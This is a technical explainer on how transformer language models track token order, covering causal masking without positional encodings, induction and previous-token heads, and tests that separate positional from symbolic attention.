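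In the earlier example, the first layer's output at the full stop is the same for "dog bites man ." and "man bites dog .", but the positions before it have read different things:

| Position | Tokens read in "dog bites man ." | Tokens read in "man bites dog ." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | man |
| 2 | dog, bites | man, bites |
| 3 | dog, bites, man | man, bites, dog |
| 4 | all four | all four |

In "dog bites man." and "man bites dog.", the causal mask lets "bites" attend only to itself and the word before it. If a first-layer head attends equally to both, its output at "bites" is half the value of "bites" plus half the value of "dog" in the first sentence or "man" in the second. A second-layer head at the full stop can then attend to "bites" and copy the part that came from "dog" or "man", which identifies who did the biting. The second layer still treats its input as an unordered bag of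 vectors, but the bags for the two sentences now contain different vectors.

Irie describes this as a stack of set processors that together behave like a sequence processor. Swapping only the first two tokens of a text changes the vectors the second layer attends to at every position.

The causal mask alone provides no order information when every token in the text is the same. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove that a model without positional encodings then gives the same output at every position, regardless of how many layers it has. This is because averaging any number of identical vectors gives the same vector. If the first token is different, the outputs can vary by position.

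### How a model can count tokens

Kazemnejad and colleagues use such a start token to prove that the first layer can recover every token's absolute index. They choose the weights by hand:

1. Every embedding has a 1 in its first coordinate. The second coordinate is 1 for the start token and 0 for all other tokens, and the third is 0 for every token.
2. One head computes its keys from the first coordinate only, so all keys are identical and a query gives every token the same score. At position $t$ the mask leaves $t$ tokens, and the softmax gives each of them the weight $1/t$.
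3. The head computes its values from the second coordinate, so only the start token contributes to the weighted sum. The result is $1/t$, and the head writes it into the third coordinate.
4. The feed-forward network converts $1/t$ into $t$.

From the second layer on, a head can turn two indices into a distance. It builds the query $(1, -t)$ at position $t$ and the key $(j, 1)$ at position $j$, and their dot product is

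$$1\cdot j + (-t)\cdot 1 = -(t-j)$$

This is the same penalty as ALiBi with a slope of 1. The head's other coordinates add the usual content match. The feed-forward network could write a different function of $t$ into the third coordinate to give the head a different preference for distance.

The count becomes less precise as the text gets longer. The start token's share is 0.5 at $t=2$ and 0.33 at $t=3$, but 0.0100 at $t=100$ and 0.0099 at $t=101$. Neighbouring values differ by $1/(t(t+1))$, so the feed-forward network has to turn a difference of 0.0001 into a difference of 1 at the hundredth token, and a difference of 0.000001 at the thousandth. In bfloat16, a common training format with eight significant binary digits, 1/190 and 1/191 round to the same value. A model can use a finer format or combine several heads, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic and a feed-forward network as wide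 as necessary. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and doesn't show that training finds them.

### What trained models do without encodings

Many papers credit Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) with discovering, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, that causal language models work without positional encodings. Irie traces the discovery to a 2019 study, on which Irie was first author, that trained models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without encodings. Removing sinusoidal encodings improved that study's language models, which were trained on books, whereas Haviv and colleagues found that models did slightly worse without encodings.

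They trained models of four sizes on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, with 1,024 tokens per text. The table gives perplexities:

| Parameters | No encoding | Learned position vectors | Sinusoidal position vectors | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
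| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

The models without encodings came last at every size, but only slightly behind those with learned vectors. Their gap to ALiBi shrank from 2.21 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. However, the gap grew with text length, from 0.33 on texts of 256 tokens to 0.81 on texts of 2,048 at 1.3 billion parameters.

The causal mask was essential. Haviv and colleagues also trained models that fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions. These models reached perplexities between 4.00 and 4.07 with position encodings, and 147 without them.

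Probes tested whether the 1.3-billion-parameter model had learned absolute positions. Each probe was trained on the vectors from one layer to predict a token's index, from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer, the predictions were no better than chance. Within four layers, the probes could detect position information, and by the middle of the network their predictions were about as accurate as those for the model with learned position vectors. Accuracy was highest near the start of the text and declined later on, as one would expect from a count based on $1/t$.

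To test whether the model uses this information, they also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token and measured how well the model predicted that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on order, but the test doesn't show whether it uses absolute index in particular, because shuffling also breaks up phrases and separates neighbouring words.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention weights between models with and without position encodings, using the most similar pair of heads in each layer. The weights of models without encodings were closest to those of models with T5's distance bias and least like those of models with sinusoidal vectors or rotary encoding. They conclude that training leads models without encodings to use relative distance. This is compatible with the probe results, since their construction computes the index first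 and then distances. But two heads can attend to the same tokens for different reasons, so similar weights are weak evidence about the mechanism.

On the longer test examples of the ten small tasks described earlier, models without encodings did as well as those with T5's bias or better. Larger models gave a less favourable picture. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on program code, using texts of 1,024 tokens, and then gave them more context. These are the perplexities on files of 1,750 to 2,000 tokens:

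| Tokens of context | No encoding | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| 1,400 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 4.58 | 4.11 | 2,054 |

The rotary model performed best at the training length but failed at slightly longer lengths. The model without positional encodings could still use 1,400 tokens, but not 1,600.

### Similar vectors at nearby positions

Zuo and colleagues propose that position information lies in the similarity between token vectors. Neighbouring tokens attend to almost the same text, so their vectors after the first layer should be more alike than those of tokens far apart.

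A simple case shows how large the effect is. Suppose a head attends uniformly and the value vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is roughly true of random vectors with many dimensions. The output at position $m$ is then $y_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\le m} v_i$, and its length is $1/\sqrt{m}$. For a later position $n$, the two outputs share $m$ terms, which gives the dot product $m\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them:

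$$\cos(y_m, y_n) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

| Position | Length of the output | Cosine with the next position | Cosine with the position ten later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

Closer positions always have the larger cosine, though the differences shrink as the text gets longer, like the differences between values of $1/t$. The first column illustrates another proposal, from 2023, in which Chi and colleagues argued that the spread of a vector's coordinates, essentially its length, indicates position because it shrinks along the text. Uniform averaging therefore reduces the start token's share, shortens the vectors and makes neighbouring vectors similar, and the question is which of these effects a trained model uses to track position.

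For a given token, Zuo and colleagues measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens has the more similar vector. Chance would give a score of 0.5. They trained six-layer models without positional encodings on four tasks, including adding numbers and reversing a string of digits. The score was close to 0.5 for the embeddings and between 0.80 and 0.95 after the first layer. It peaked at 0.96 or more in the second or third layer and was still between 0.76 and 0.85 in the last.

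Untrained models scored at least 0.97 after the first layer. The pattern therefore exists without any learning, and a model can build on it from the start of training. For the same reason, finding it in a trained model doesn't show that the model uses it. The pattern also depends on the usual small starting weights and disappeared when they were ten times as large.

The measurements are evidence against vector length as the main signal. In the trained models, the lengths no longer reliably followed token order, and in one example they followed the reverse order in the last layer, while the similarity pattern survived. The measurements don't distinguish between similarity and the start token's share as the main signal, because a coordinate that contains $1/t$ also makes neighbouring vectors more alike, so a counting model would show the same pattern.

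The probe results of Haviv and colleagues fit counting somewhat better than similarity. A head can use similarity to identify which earlier tokens are close to the current one, but similarity only appears when two vectors are compared, and their probe predicted the index from one vector at a time. A more direct test could use texts with varied tokens but no fixed opening token, which would remove the reference point for the count and leave the similarity pattern in place.

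### Where the mask alone falls short

A single masked layer can't copy the token at a given offset, because it treats the earlier tokens as unordered. In *Sparse attention 2*, Liu (2026) trained a toy model with one attention layer and no feed-forward network to repeat the second-to-last token of a text. With two-token texts, the model succeeded by placing the token embeddings on a circle and matching queries and keys in reverse, so that every token had its lowest attention score with itself. The head therefore attended to the only other token, which was the answer.

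With longer texts the head could still avoid the current token, but it could not choose among the rest. Liu gives the best possible perplexity as $V(C-2)/(C-1)$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and texts of length $C$. This can't be a general limit, because it gives 0 for two-token texts and perplexity is never below 1. Also, a model that gave equal probability to each of the $C-1$ earlier tokens would already reach a perplexity of $C-1$. The formula may still describe what the tiny models in the experiment achieved.

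Liu's *Sparse attention 4* adds a learned vector for each index and finds that the same kind of model can then solve the task approximately, with four-token texts and a vocabulary of 30. Because all the texts had the same length, the previous token was always at index 3, and the model could have learned that index without learning anything about distance.

In *Sparse attention 7*, Liu trained models without positional encodings to retrieve the token at a given position in a ten-token text, using a separate model for each position. One-layer models could retrieve only the last token, which is the current one. Two-layer models easily retrieved tokens near either end but had trouble with those in the middle, and neither a third layer nor larger embeddings changed this. These models contained only attention layers. When Liu added feed-forward networks and the residual stream, an uneven pattern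 of easier and harder positions replaced the long stretch of failures in the middle. The counting construction also needs a feed-forward network, so the attention-only results don't refute it.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tests more directly whether training leads a masked model to imitate an encoding, using training data that rewarded a preference for certain places in the text. Models with sinusoidal vectors or rotary encoding learned to favour either end of the text. Masked models without encodings learned to favour only the beginning, although a model with a full encoding should have been able to favour any place. The result is consistent with the proof that a mask can support an encoding, but training did not produce one in this experiment.

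### What such models can compute in principle

Two theoretical results from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions, because they rest on different assumptions.

*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies models that read a string of any length once and accept or reject it. The models have a causal mask but no positional encodings, store numbers to a fixed number of digits regardless of the string's length, and add up attention terms from left to right. Under these conditions, each head has only finitely many internal states. With ordinary softmax attention, the models can recognise only star-free languages, which are sets of strings definable without counting in cycles. Such a model can check whether a "b" ever follows an "a", but however many layers or heads it has, it can't decide for strings of every length whether the number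 of 1s is even.

This agrees with the rounding problem in the $1/t$ construction, since a count kept to a fixed number of digits eventually stops changing. The limit concerns strings of unlimited length, so a model may still get the parity of short strings right. The theorem also doesn't show that positional encodings would help, because its proof relies on a token having the same effect at every position and so doesn't cover models with encodings.

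*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (Li, Mao and Teng, 2026) proves that a one-layer model without positional encodings is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer program can. The model writes out intermediate steps as tokens and attends only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Each new token normally pushes the oldest one out of the window.

The model identifies which token left the window by comparing counts. Suppose the window contains "a b b", and the model then writes "c", which pushes out "a". The number of "a"s changes from odd to even, and the number of "c"s from even to odd. Writing "c" explains the change in "c"s, so the change in "a"s shows that "a" left. The model can therefore use the window as a queue, adding tokens at one end and reading them off at the other, and a machine with a queue and a finite memory can simulate any computer.

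The result depends on weights chosen by hand. It also assumes that the model can let the window grow by one token instead of dropping the oldest, and that the number of digits it uses grows with the logarithm of the window's length. Nowak and colleagues rule out growing precision, and their models don't write intermediate steps. Li and colleagues point out that their model has no information about a token's position within the window. Rearranging the tokens in the window, apart from the newest, would not change the model's next step. All its information about order comes from the sequence in which tokens leave the window.

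### Removing encodings after training

Masked models can do without positional encodings, but nearly all developers still use them. Gelberg and colleagues trained one model with rotary encoding and one without any encoding on 16 billion tokens, and the one without had a higher loss throughout training.

Gelberg and colleagues trace the difference between models with and without positional encodings to the start of training. The initial embeddings are small random vectors that lie close together. Averaging such vectors can't spread them out, so they stay close together in every layer, and attention stays nearly uniform. The learning signal that would make a head prefer one position over another is then weak. They measured this signal in untrained models for two simple patterns, attending to the current token and attending to the previous one. It was much weaker without encodings, and the gap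 grew in deeper layers. From the first training step, rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, even when all the tokens are the same.

DroPE trains a model with rotary encoding and removes the encoding near the end of training. One test removed it after 14,000 steps and continued training for another 2,000 at the original text length. The resulting model matched the perplexity of one that kept its encoding for all 16,000 steps, and it beat one that never had an encoding. The DroPE model and the model that never had an encoding ended with the same design and trained for the same number of steps, so the latter did worse because of how it had learned, not because of what it could represent.

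Removing the encoding is meant to help a model handle longer texts. Rotary models are usually adapted to longer texts by slowing their rotations, which keeps the angles within the range covered in training. YaRN, a popular version of this method, leaves the fast pairs almost unchanged and slows the slow ones the most. Heads that match content tend to use those slow pairs, so the change disturbs their matches, especially with distant tokens.

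Gelberg and colleagues tested retrieval by hiding a piece of information in a text twice as long as the training texts. Without further training, models using YaRN kept perplexity steady but retrieved the information only about as well as a model whose input was cut to the training length. Perplexity didn't reveal this failure because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. DroPE models could retrieve information at the longer length, also without training on long texts. They report similar benefits for existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. The comparison favours DroPE in one respect, because it left out the training on long texts that developers normally do after applying YaRN.

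### Mixing heads with and without encodings

A model can also use a position encoding in only some of its heads from the start, so that those heads supply order while the rest match content at any distance.

*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) compares mixtures of heads after further training on long texts. Some of its 3-billion-parameter models combine sliding-window heads with heads that use either rotary encoding or no encoding. On one long-context measure, the version with no encoding in those other heads scored 50.5, and the rotary version scored 40.6. The study also replaced the sliding-window heads with gated linear attention, which carries a running summary of the text forward, and the scores were 47.4 without encoding and 36.6 with rotary encoding.

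The type of head combined with heads that have no positional encoding also affects performance. Among the smallest models, with 376 million parameters, a mixture that used rotary heads had an overall score of 22.8. Replacing the rotary heads with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a memory token by token, raised the score to 29.9. Recurrent heads process tokens in order without positional encoding, so the higher-scoring mixture got its order information from recurrence and the causal mask.

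## Previous-token heads and induction heads

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" appears and "Marie" appears again later, the induction head raises the probability of "Curie". The induction head usually depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at "Curie" that the token before it was "Marie".

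### The helix in GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,024 learned position vectors, each with 768 coordinates. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three directions account for about 90% of the variation among these vectors. In that three-dimensional space, the vectors form a helix, ordered by position along the coil. Only the first and last vectors lie clearly off it. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, and eight had a clear helix. Token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so a head can read position with little interference from token identity.

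A helix suits relative distance because one step along it is the same movement everywhere, a rotation by a fixed angle $\omega$ plus a small shift along the axis. As with sinusoidal position vectors, a query-key matrix can rotate the circular part by any angle $\varphi$ before it matches two positions. Leaving out the axis, the position part of the score is then

$$p_iMp_j^\top = S\cos\big((i-j)\,\omega - \varphi\big)$$

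where $S$ depends on the size of the head's weights. With $\varphi = \omega$, the score peaks at the previous token, which is how Elhage and colleagues explain the positional heads in their one-layer models.

Placing positions along a straight line would also make every step between them the same. Commenters on Yedidia's post suggested that normalisation rules this out, because rescaling vectors to a similar length removes most of the difference between points on a line through the origin.

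If the helix turns slowly, the peak at the previous token is very flat. Suppose a full turn takes 500 tokens, so $\omega$ is about 0.0126. The previous token then scores $S$ and the token before it scores $0.99992\,S$. For the previous token to get twice the weight of the one before it, $S$ would have to be almost 9,000.

A quarter turn works much better. With $\varphi = -\pi/2$, the score becomes $-S\sin((i-j)\omega)$, which rises steadily towards later tokens, and an $S$ of about 55 gives the same two-to-one ratio. The causal mask removes the tokens after the current one, so the current token would score highest. The head therefore also needs a content term that lowers the score of any token identical to the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

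Several heads in the third and fourth layers of GPT-2 small appear to work like this. Their scores rise towards recent tokens and drop at the current one. A much sharper previous-token head in the fifth layer seems to combine their signals. Replacing each position vector with the average of its group of ten barely changes this head's attention, so it can't depend on each token's exact index. It must also use order information that earlier heads obtain with the help of the causal mask. The head has trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row, as expected if the earlier heads penalise copies of the current token.

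### Running a head on positions alone and on tokens alone

Removing either the token embeddings or the position vectors from the input separates the two sources of a first-layer head's attention score. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports this test on a model smaller than GPT-2 small, with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports that this model's position vectors also form a helix.

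The test used random tokens after a marker that opens the text, and averaged the results. For a query at index 8, the attention was as follows:

| Input to the head | Start marker (index 0) | Two tokens back (6) | Previous token (7) | Current token (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position vectors only | almost none | almost none | almost all | almost none |
| Token embeddings only | almost all | almost none | almost none | almost none |
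| Both | large share | about 0.07 | large share | about 0.07 |

The head can find the previous token from position vectors alone, but not from token embeddings alone. With only token embeddings, the start marker gets a higher average score than the other positions, which all score about the same. Attending to the marker does little harm. Elhage and colleagues note that heads often attend to such a token when nothing matches, and that its value vector is small, so the head copies almost nothing.

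The head attends less to the previous token when given the full input than when given position vectors alone. A likely reason is that normalisation rescales the input to a standard length, which a position vector takes up entirely when alone but normally shares with a token embedding. The position-only run therefore probably exaggerates how sharply the head picks out the previous token on normal inputs.

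Another head in the same layer attends two tokens back. With position vectors alone, it gave 0.59 of its attention to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three back. Adding the token embeddings spread its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

The previous-token head also can't look back from index 1 to index 0 using position vectors alone. Induction fails too when the repeated pair starts at index 0. When a pair A B stood at indices 1 and 2 and A appeared again later, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When the pair started at index 0, with no start marker, the probability was 0.0000072. The head's failure may not be the cause, since the model probably always had a start marker at index 0 in training and may handle other tokens there badly for several reasons.

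### Previous-token heads with rotary encoding

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful*, turn the phase gap from the earlier rotary example into a previous-token head. They give every token the same query, $\psi$, and the same key, which is $\psi$ rotated ahead by one step. For a single pair of coordinates with frequency $g$, and without the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the weight on the previous token is

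$$a_{i,i-1} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i-1}\exp\!\big(|\psi|^2\,[\cos((i-j-1)g)-1]\big)}$$

At the standard frequencies, the cosine equals 1 only at distance 1, so every exponent in the sum is negative. Making $\psi$ longer pushes the sum towards 0 and the weight towards 1. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum text length, the weight can come as close to 1 as desired.

A single pair would need an extremely long $\psi$ because of the near-ties between distances mentioned earlier, which several frequencies together remove.

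One of the 16 first-layer heads in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, is a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues found that it closely resembles their construction and relies on the fastest rotations. They also found a head that combines position with content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the start marker.

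A head without a position encoding can't be a reliable previous-token head if it works in isolation. The proof uses a start marker followed by the same token twice. When the head attends from the last position, the two copies have identical keys and receive equal weights. The marker also receives some weight, so the previous token always gets less than half. The proof applies only to first-layer heads, because deeper ones can use order information from the causal mask.

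### How induction works, step by step

Take the text "A B … A", in which the letters stand for any tokens. The model should now predict B.

| Step | What happens | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At B, the previous-token head attends to the first A | Position: A is one place back |
| 2 | The head copies A's identity into the residual stream at B, beside B's own identity | Content |
| 3 | At the second A, the induction head's query matches the key at B, which contains the record of A | Content |
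| 4 | The induction head copies B's own identity and raises B's score as the next token | Content |

Only step 1 has to use position. The induction head can match A at any distance, so the second A can come ten or five hundred tokens after the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains why this takes two heads in different layers. The induction head has to attend to B based on the token before B. A head in a one-layer model computes its attention score from only the query token and the key token, so the token before B can't affect the score.

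A simple formula shows how the two heads combine. Let $a_{jm}$ be the weight that the earlier head gives to position $m$ when it reads from position $j$. Suppose the induction head adds $S$ for a perfect record of the current token and nothing for a record of any other token. Its score for position $j$ is then

$$s_{ij} = S\sum_{m:\,t_m=t_i} a_{jm}$$

The sum is the share of attention that the earlier head, at position $j$, gave to copies of the current token. If the previous-token head is perfect and A has occurred only once before, this share is 1 at B and 0 everywhere else.

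Now make the earlier head token-only, so that distance no longer affects its scores. In the simplest case, its table gives every pair of tokens the same score, and it averages over everything the mask lets it read. The table below compares the two cases for the text "A B C D A" after a start marker, with $S = 6$:

| Token | Record of A, previous-token head | Induction head's weight | Record of A, token-only head | Induction head's weight |
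|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A | 0 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| A (current) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With the previous-token head, the induction head puts 99% of its attention on B and copies it. With the token-only head, every token from the first A onwards has some record of A, which is strongest at A itself. The induction head then puts 63% of its attention on the two copies of A, so the model would tend to predict A again.

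The mask gives a little information about order, because B's record of A is slightly stronger than C's. But like the count based on $1/t$, this signal weakens as the text gets longer.

Giving the earlier head a more selective table doesn't solve the problem. If B's query matched A strongly, B would have a clear record of A in both "A B" and "A C D B", where A is three tokens back. The induction head couldn't distinguish a B that directly follows A from one that comes later.

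Elhage and colleagues point out that models that add position vectors to the embeddings can also do induction another way. One head finds the earlier A and copies its position vector to the current token. A later head rotates that vector forward by one step and attends to the token at the resulting position. This method uses position after matching A, whereas the usual method uses it before. Rotary encoding puts no position vectors into the residual stream, so a head has none to copy.

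### What one-layer models do instead

One-layer models lack the record of which token came before, so they use the skip-trigrams introduced earlier, "A … B predicts C", where B is the current token.

Most of the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined copy, meaning that they raise the predicted probability of the tokens they attend to. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did this. Copying heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the training data.

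Suppose a text mentions "red wine" and then "white bread", and the current token is again "white". Both "wine" and "bread" can follow "white", so a copying head may attend to both, and more strongly to "wine" if "white wine" is the more common phrase in the training data. An induction head attends to "bread" because "white" came just before it in this text.

Some skip-trigrams resemble induction. The name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because training has linked these particular tokens, whereas an induction head can complete a pair that never occurred in training.

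Skip-trigrams also produce errors such as the earlier "keep … in bay", because a head's effect on a prediction is roughly $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the next. Neither factor depends on both $b$ and $c$.

Induction heads can make a different kind of mistake by repeating an earlier pair of words when the text does not. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there during the stage of training when induction heads formed.

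### Evidence from small models

Elhage and colleagues identified the mechanism by examining the weights of a two-layer attention-only model. They measured how strongly the queries, keys and values of each second-layer head draw on the output of each first-layer head. The keys of the induction heads drew strongly on a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token. After publication, the team found and fixed a bug in this measurement. The link remained, but two of the induction heads turned out to also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

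In a test on a sequence of random tokens that repeats three times, the induction heads still attended to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one. They did this even though training data gives no clue to which random token follows another.

They also used ablation to rule out an important role for another kind of cooperation, in which one head copies what an earlier head has already copied. They recorded all the attention patterns, held them fixed and removed these two-step copying paths. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, changed little. Because the patterns stayed fixed, the test doesn't measure how much the previous-token head affects where the induction head attends.

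Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads play a wider role in in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models didn't form induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

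Two changes that happen together needn't be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, every head mixes each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. In "A B … A", the key at B now contains part of the first A's key, which supplies order information that token-only attention lacks. The query from the second A can therefore match the key at B directly, without a previous-token head.

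One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This shows that access to the preceding token is enough to remove the obstacle in one-layer models. It is weaker evidence about how large models work, since they may also use other mechanisms.

Ablation gives the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. Removing other heads usually increased measured in-context learning. They suggest that the damaged model predicted worse in general, which left more tokens for induction to improve. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward networks, but Olsson and colleagues consider it only suggestive evidence that these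 heads account for most of the in-context learning there.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The model has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence it is given. Its predictions were uniform at first, and then it learned to predict from how often each token had occurred, ignoring order. Finally, it switched quickly to counting which tokens had followed the current one, as induction requires. The experiments and theory suggest that the simpler solution, based only on token frequency, delays this switch.

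### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, so the evidence for those models consists of correlations and examples. They examined three heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. All three attended to the right place on repeated random tokens, so they count as induction heads by the test used in small models, but two of them also matched tokens that were similar but not identical.

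One head helped translate between English, French and German. At a word in one language, it attended to the word that came next in the earlier version of the sentence. Its attention moved back and forth where the languages order their words differently, so it depended on meaning rather than a fixed distance. On random tokens, the head scored 0.85 for attending to the right token but only 0.20 for copying it. Later layers may turn its output into the translated word.

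Another head processed made-up lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each followed by a number labelling its phrase type. After "January bird", it mostly attended to the number for "April fish", which also combines a month with an animal, rather than the one for "grey bird". Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions.

These examples show that induction heads can match by meaning as well as by exact identity. They don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads, or whether each one gets its record of the preceding token from a simple previous-token head.

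### Heads that average over a window

Previous-token heads are an extreme case of attention that depends on distance. Other heads spread their attention over many tokens, with weights that decline slowly as distance increases.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, describes each first-layer head of GPT-2 small by a positional kernel, the attention pattern it would have if every token were the same. Write $\pi_i$ for the kernel's weight at place $i$, and $c(t_i)$ for a factor that depends on the token there. For a given current token, the attention weight is approximately

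$$a_i = \frac{\pi_i\,c(t_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,c(t_j)}$$

The formula is approximate because normalisation mixes token and position information. For the six heads Gibson studied in detail, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different places.

The kernels either concentrate on nearby tokens, decline slowly with distance, or are almost uniform. They keep roughly the same shape wherever the current token is in the text, so they depend mainly on relative distance, even though GPT-2 encodes absolute positions. They also depend only weakly on what the current token is.

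For a broad kernel, the denominator is an average over many tokens and changes little within one kind of text. Its stability depends on $\sum_i \pi_i^2$, which is $1/m$ for a head that attends equally to $m$ tokens and 1 for a perfect previous-token head. Gibson therefore treated the denominators of the six slowly declining heads as constants and measured them on one ordinary text. This approximation fitted program code less well, because some of the heads attend more to common words such as "the", which are rare in code.

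With constant denominators and one shared kernel, the six heads' combined effect on a neuron, a single unit in the feed-forward network, becomes a weighted sum:

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,g(t_i)$$

Here $g(t)$ is the contribution of token $t$, calculated from the model's weights and the measured denominators. Gibson fixed the current token as "the" in the middle of the text window and looked for neurons to which some tokens contribute strongly. He found hundreds of neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text, including some that were inactive on the text used for the measurement.

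One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "centre", "London" and "BBC" raise its input, while "favor", "center", "Texas" and "mom" lower it. The neuron adds up evidence from the whole window rather than relying on any single word, and nearby words count more than distant ones.

These heads add up the tokens, weighted by position, but the sum doesn't record which token follows which. Swapping "favour" and "centre" changes the sum only slightly, because their two kernel weights are similar. The heads can therefore help identify which variety of English a text uses, but they can't provide the record of adjacent tokens that induction needs.

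## Heads that follow places and heads that follow symbols

A previous-token head attends by position, while an induction head attends by matching tokens. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this difference that can be applied to any attention head. The test rearranges the earlier tokens, and a head is called positional if its attention stays at the same places and symbolic if its attention moves with the tokens.

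Let $s(x,j)$ be the score that a query at the end of the text gives to the token vector $x$ when $x$ stands at place $j$. The text has vector $x_j$ at place $j$, so the head's actual scores are $s(x_j,j)$. The two kinds of behaviour are then, for all earlier places $j$ and $k$,

$$\text{positional: } s(x_k,j)=s(x_j,j) \qquad\qquad \text{symbolic: } s(x_j,k)=s(x_j,j)$$

A positional head gives a position the same score whichever token is there, so its scores are invariant when the tokens are shuffled. A symbolic head gives a token the same score wherever it appears, so its scores are equivariant, meaning they are shuffled in the same way as the tokens. Both definitions apply to one head on one text, so a head can be positional on one prompt and symbolic on another.

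"Place" here can mean either absolute index or relative distance. The query is always at the end of the text, so the third of ten places is also seven tokens back, and the test can't show whether a head uses index or distance.

### Why uniform attention passes both tests

A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every earlier token the same score. The proof takes one line:

$$s(x_j,j) = s(x_j,k) = s(x_k,k)$$

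The first step moves token $j$ to place $k$, which doesn't change a symbolic head's score. The second replaces the token at place $k$, which doesn't change a positional head's score.

Urrutia and colleagues also prove a version for heads that only come close to the definitions. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in score when another token takes over a place, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the average squared change when a token moves to another place. Then

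$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

If both changes are small, the scores hardly vary, and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens.

### Scoring heads by swapping sentences

To measure the behaviour in trained models, they divide a prompt into blocks, swap two of them, and compare the average attention weight in each block before and after. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two weights before the swap and the two weights at the same places afterwards. The symbolic score is the same similarity with the order of the two old weights reversed. A head's final scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps count for more when the two blocks received very different amounts of attention.

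The table works this out for one swap and four imaginary heads:

| Head's behaviour | Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the place | 0.89, 0.11 | 0.89, 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Follows the token | 0.89, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Attends evenly | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
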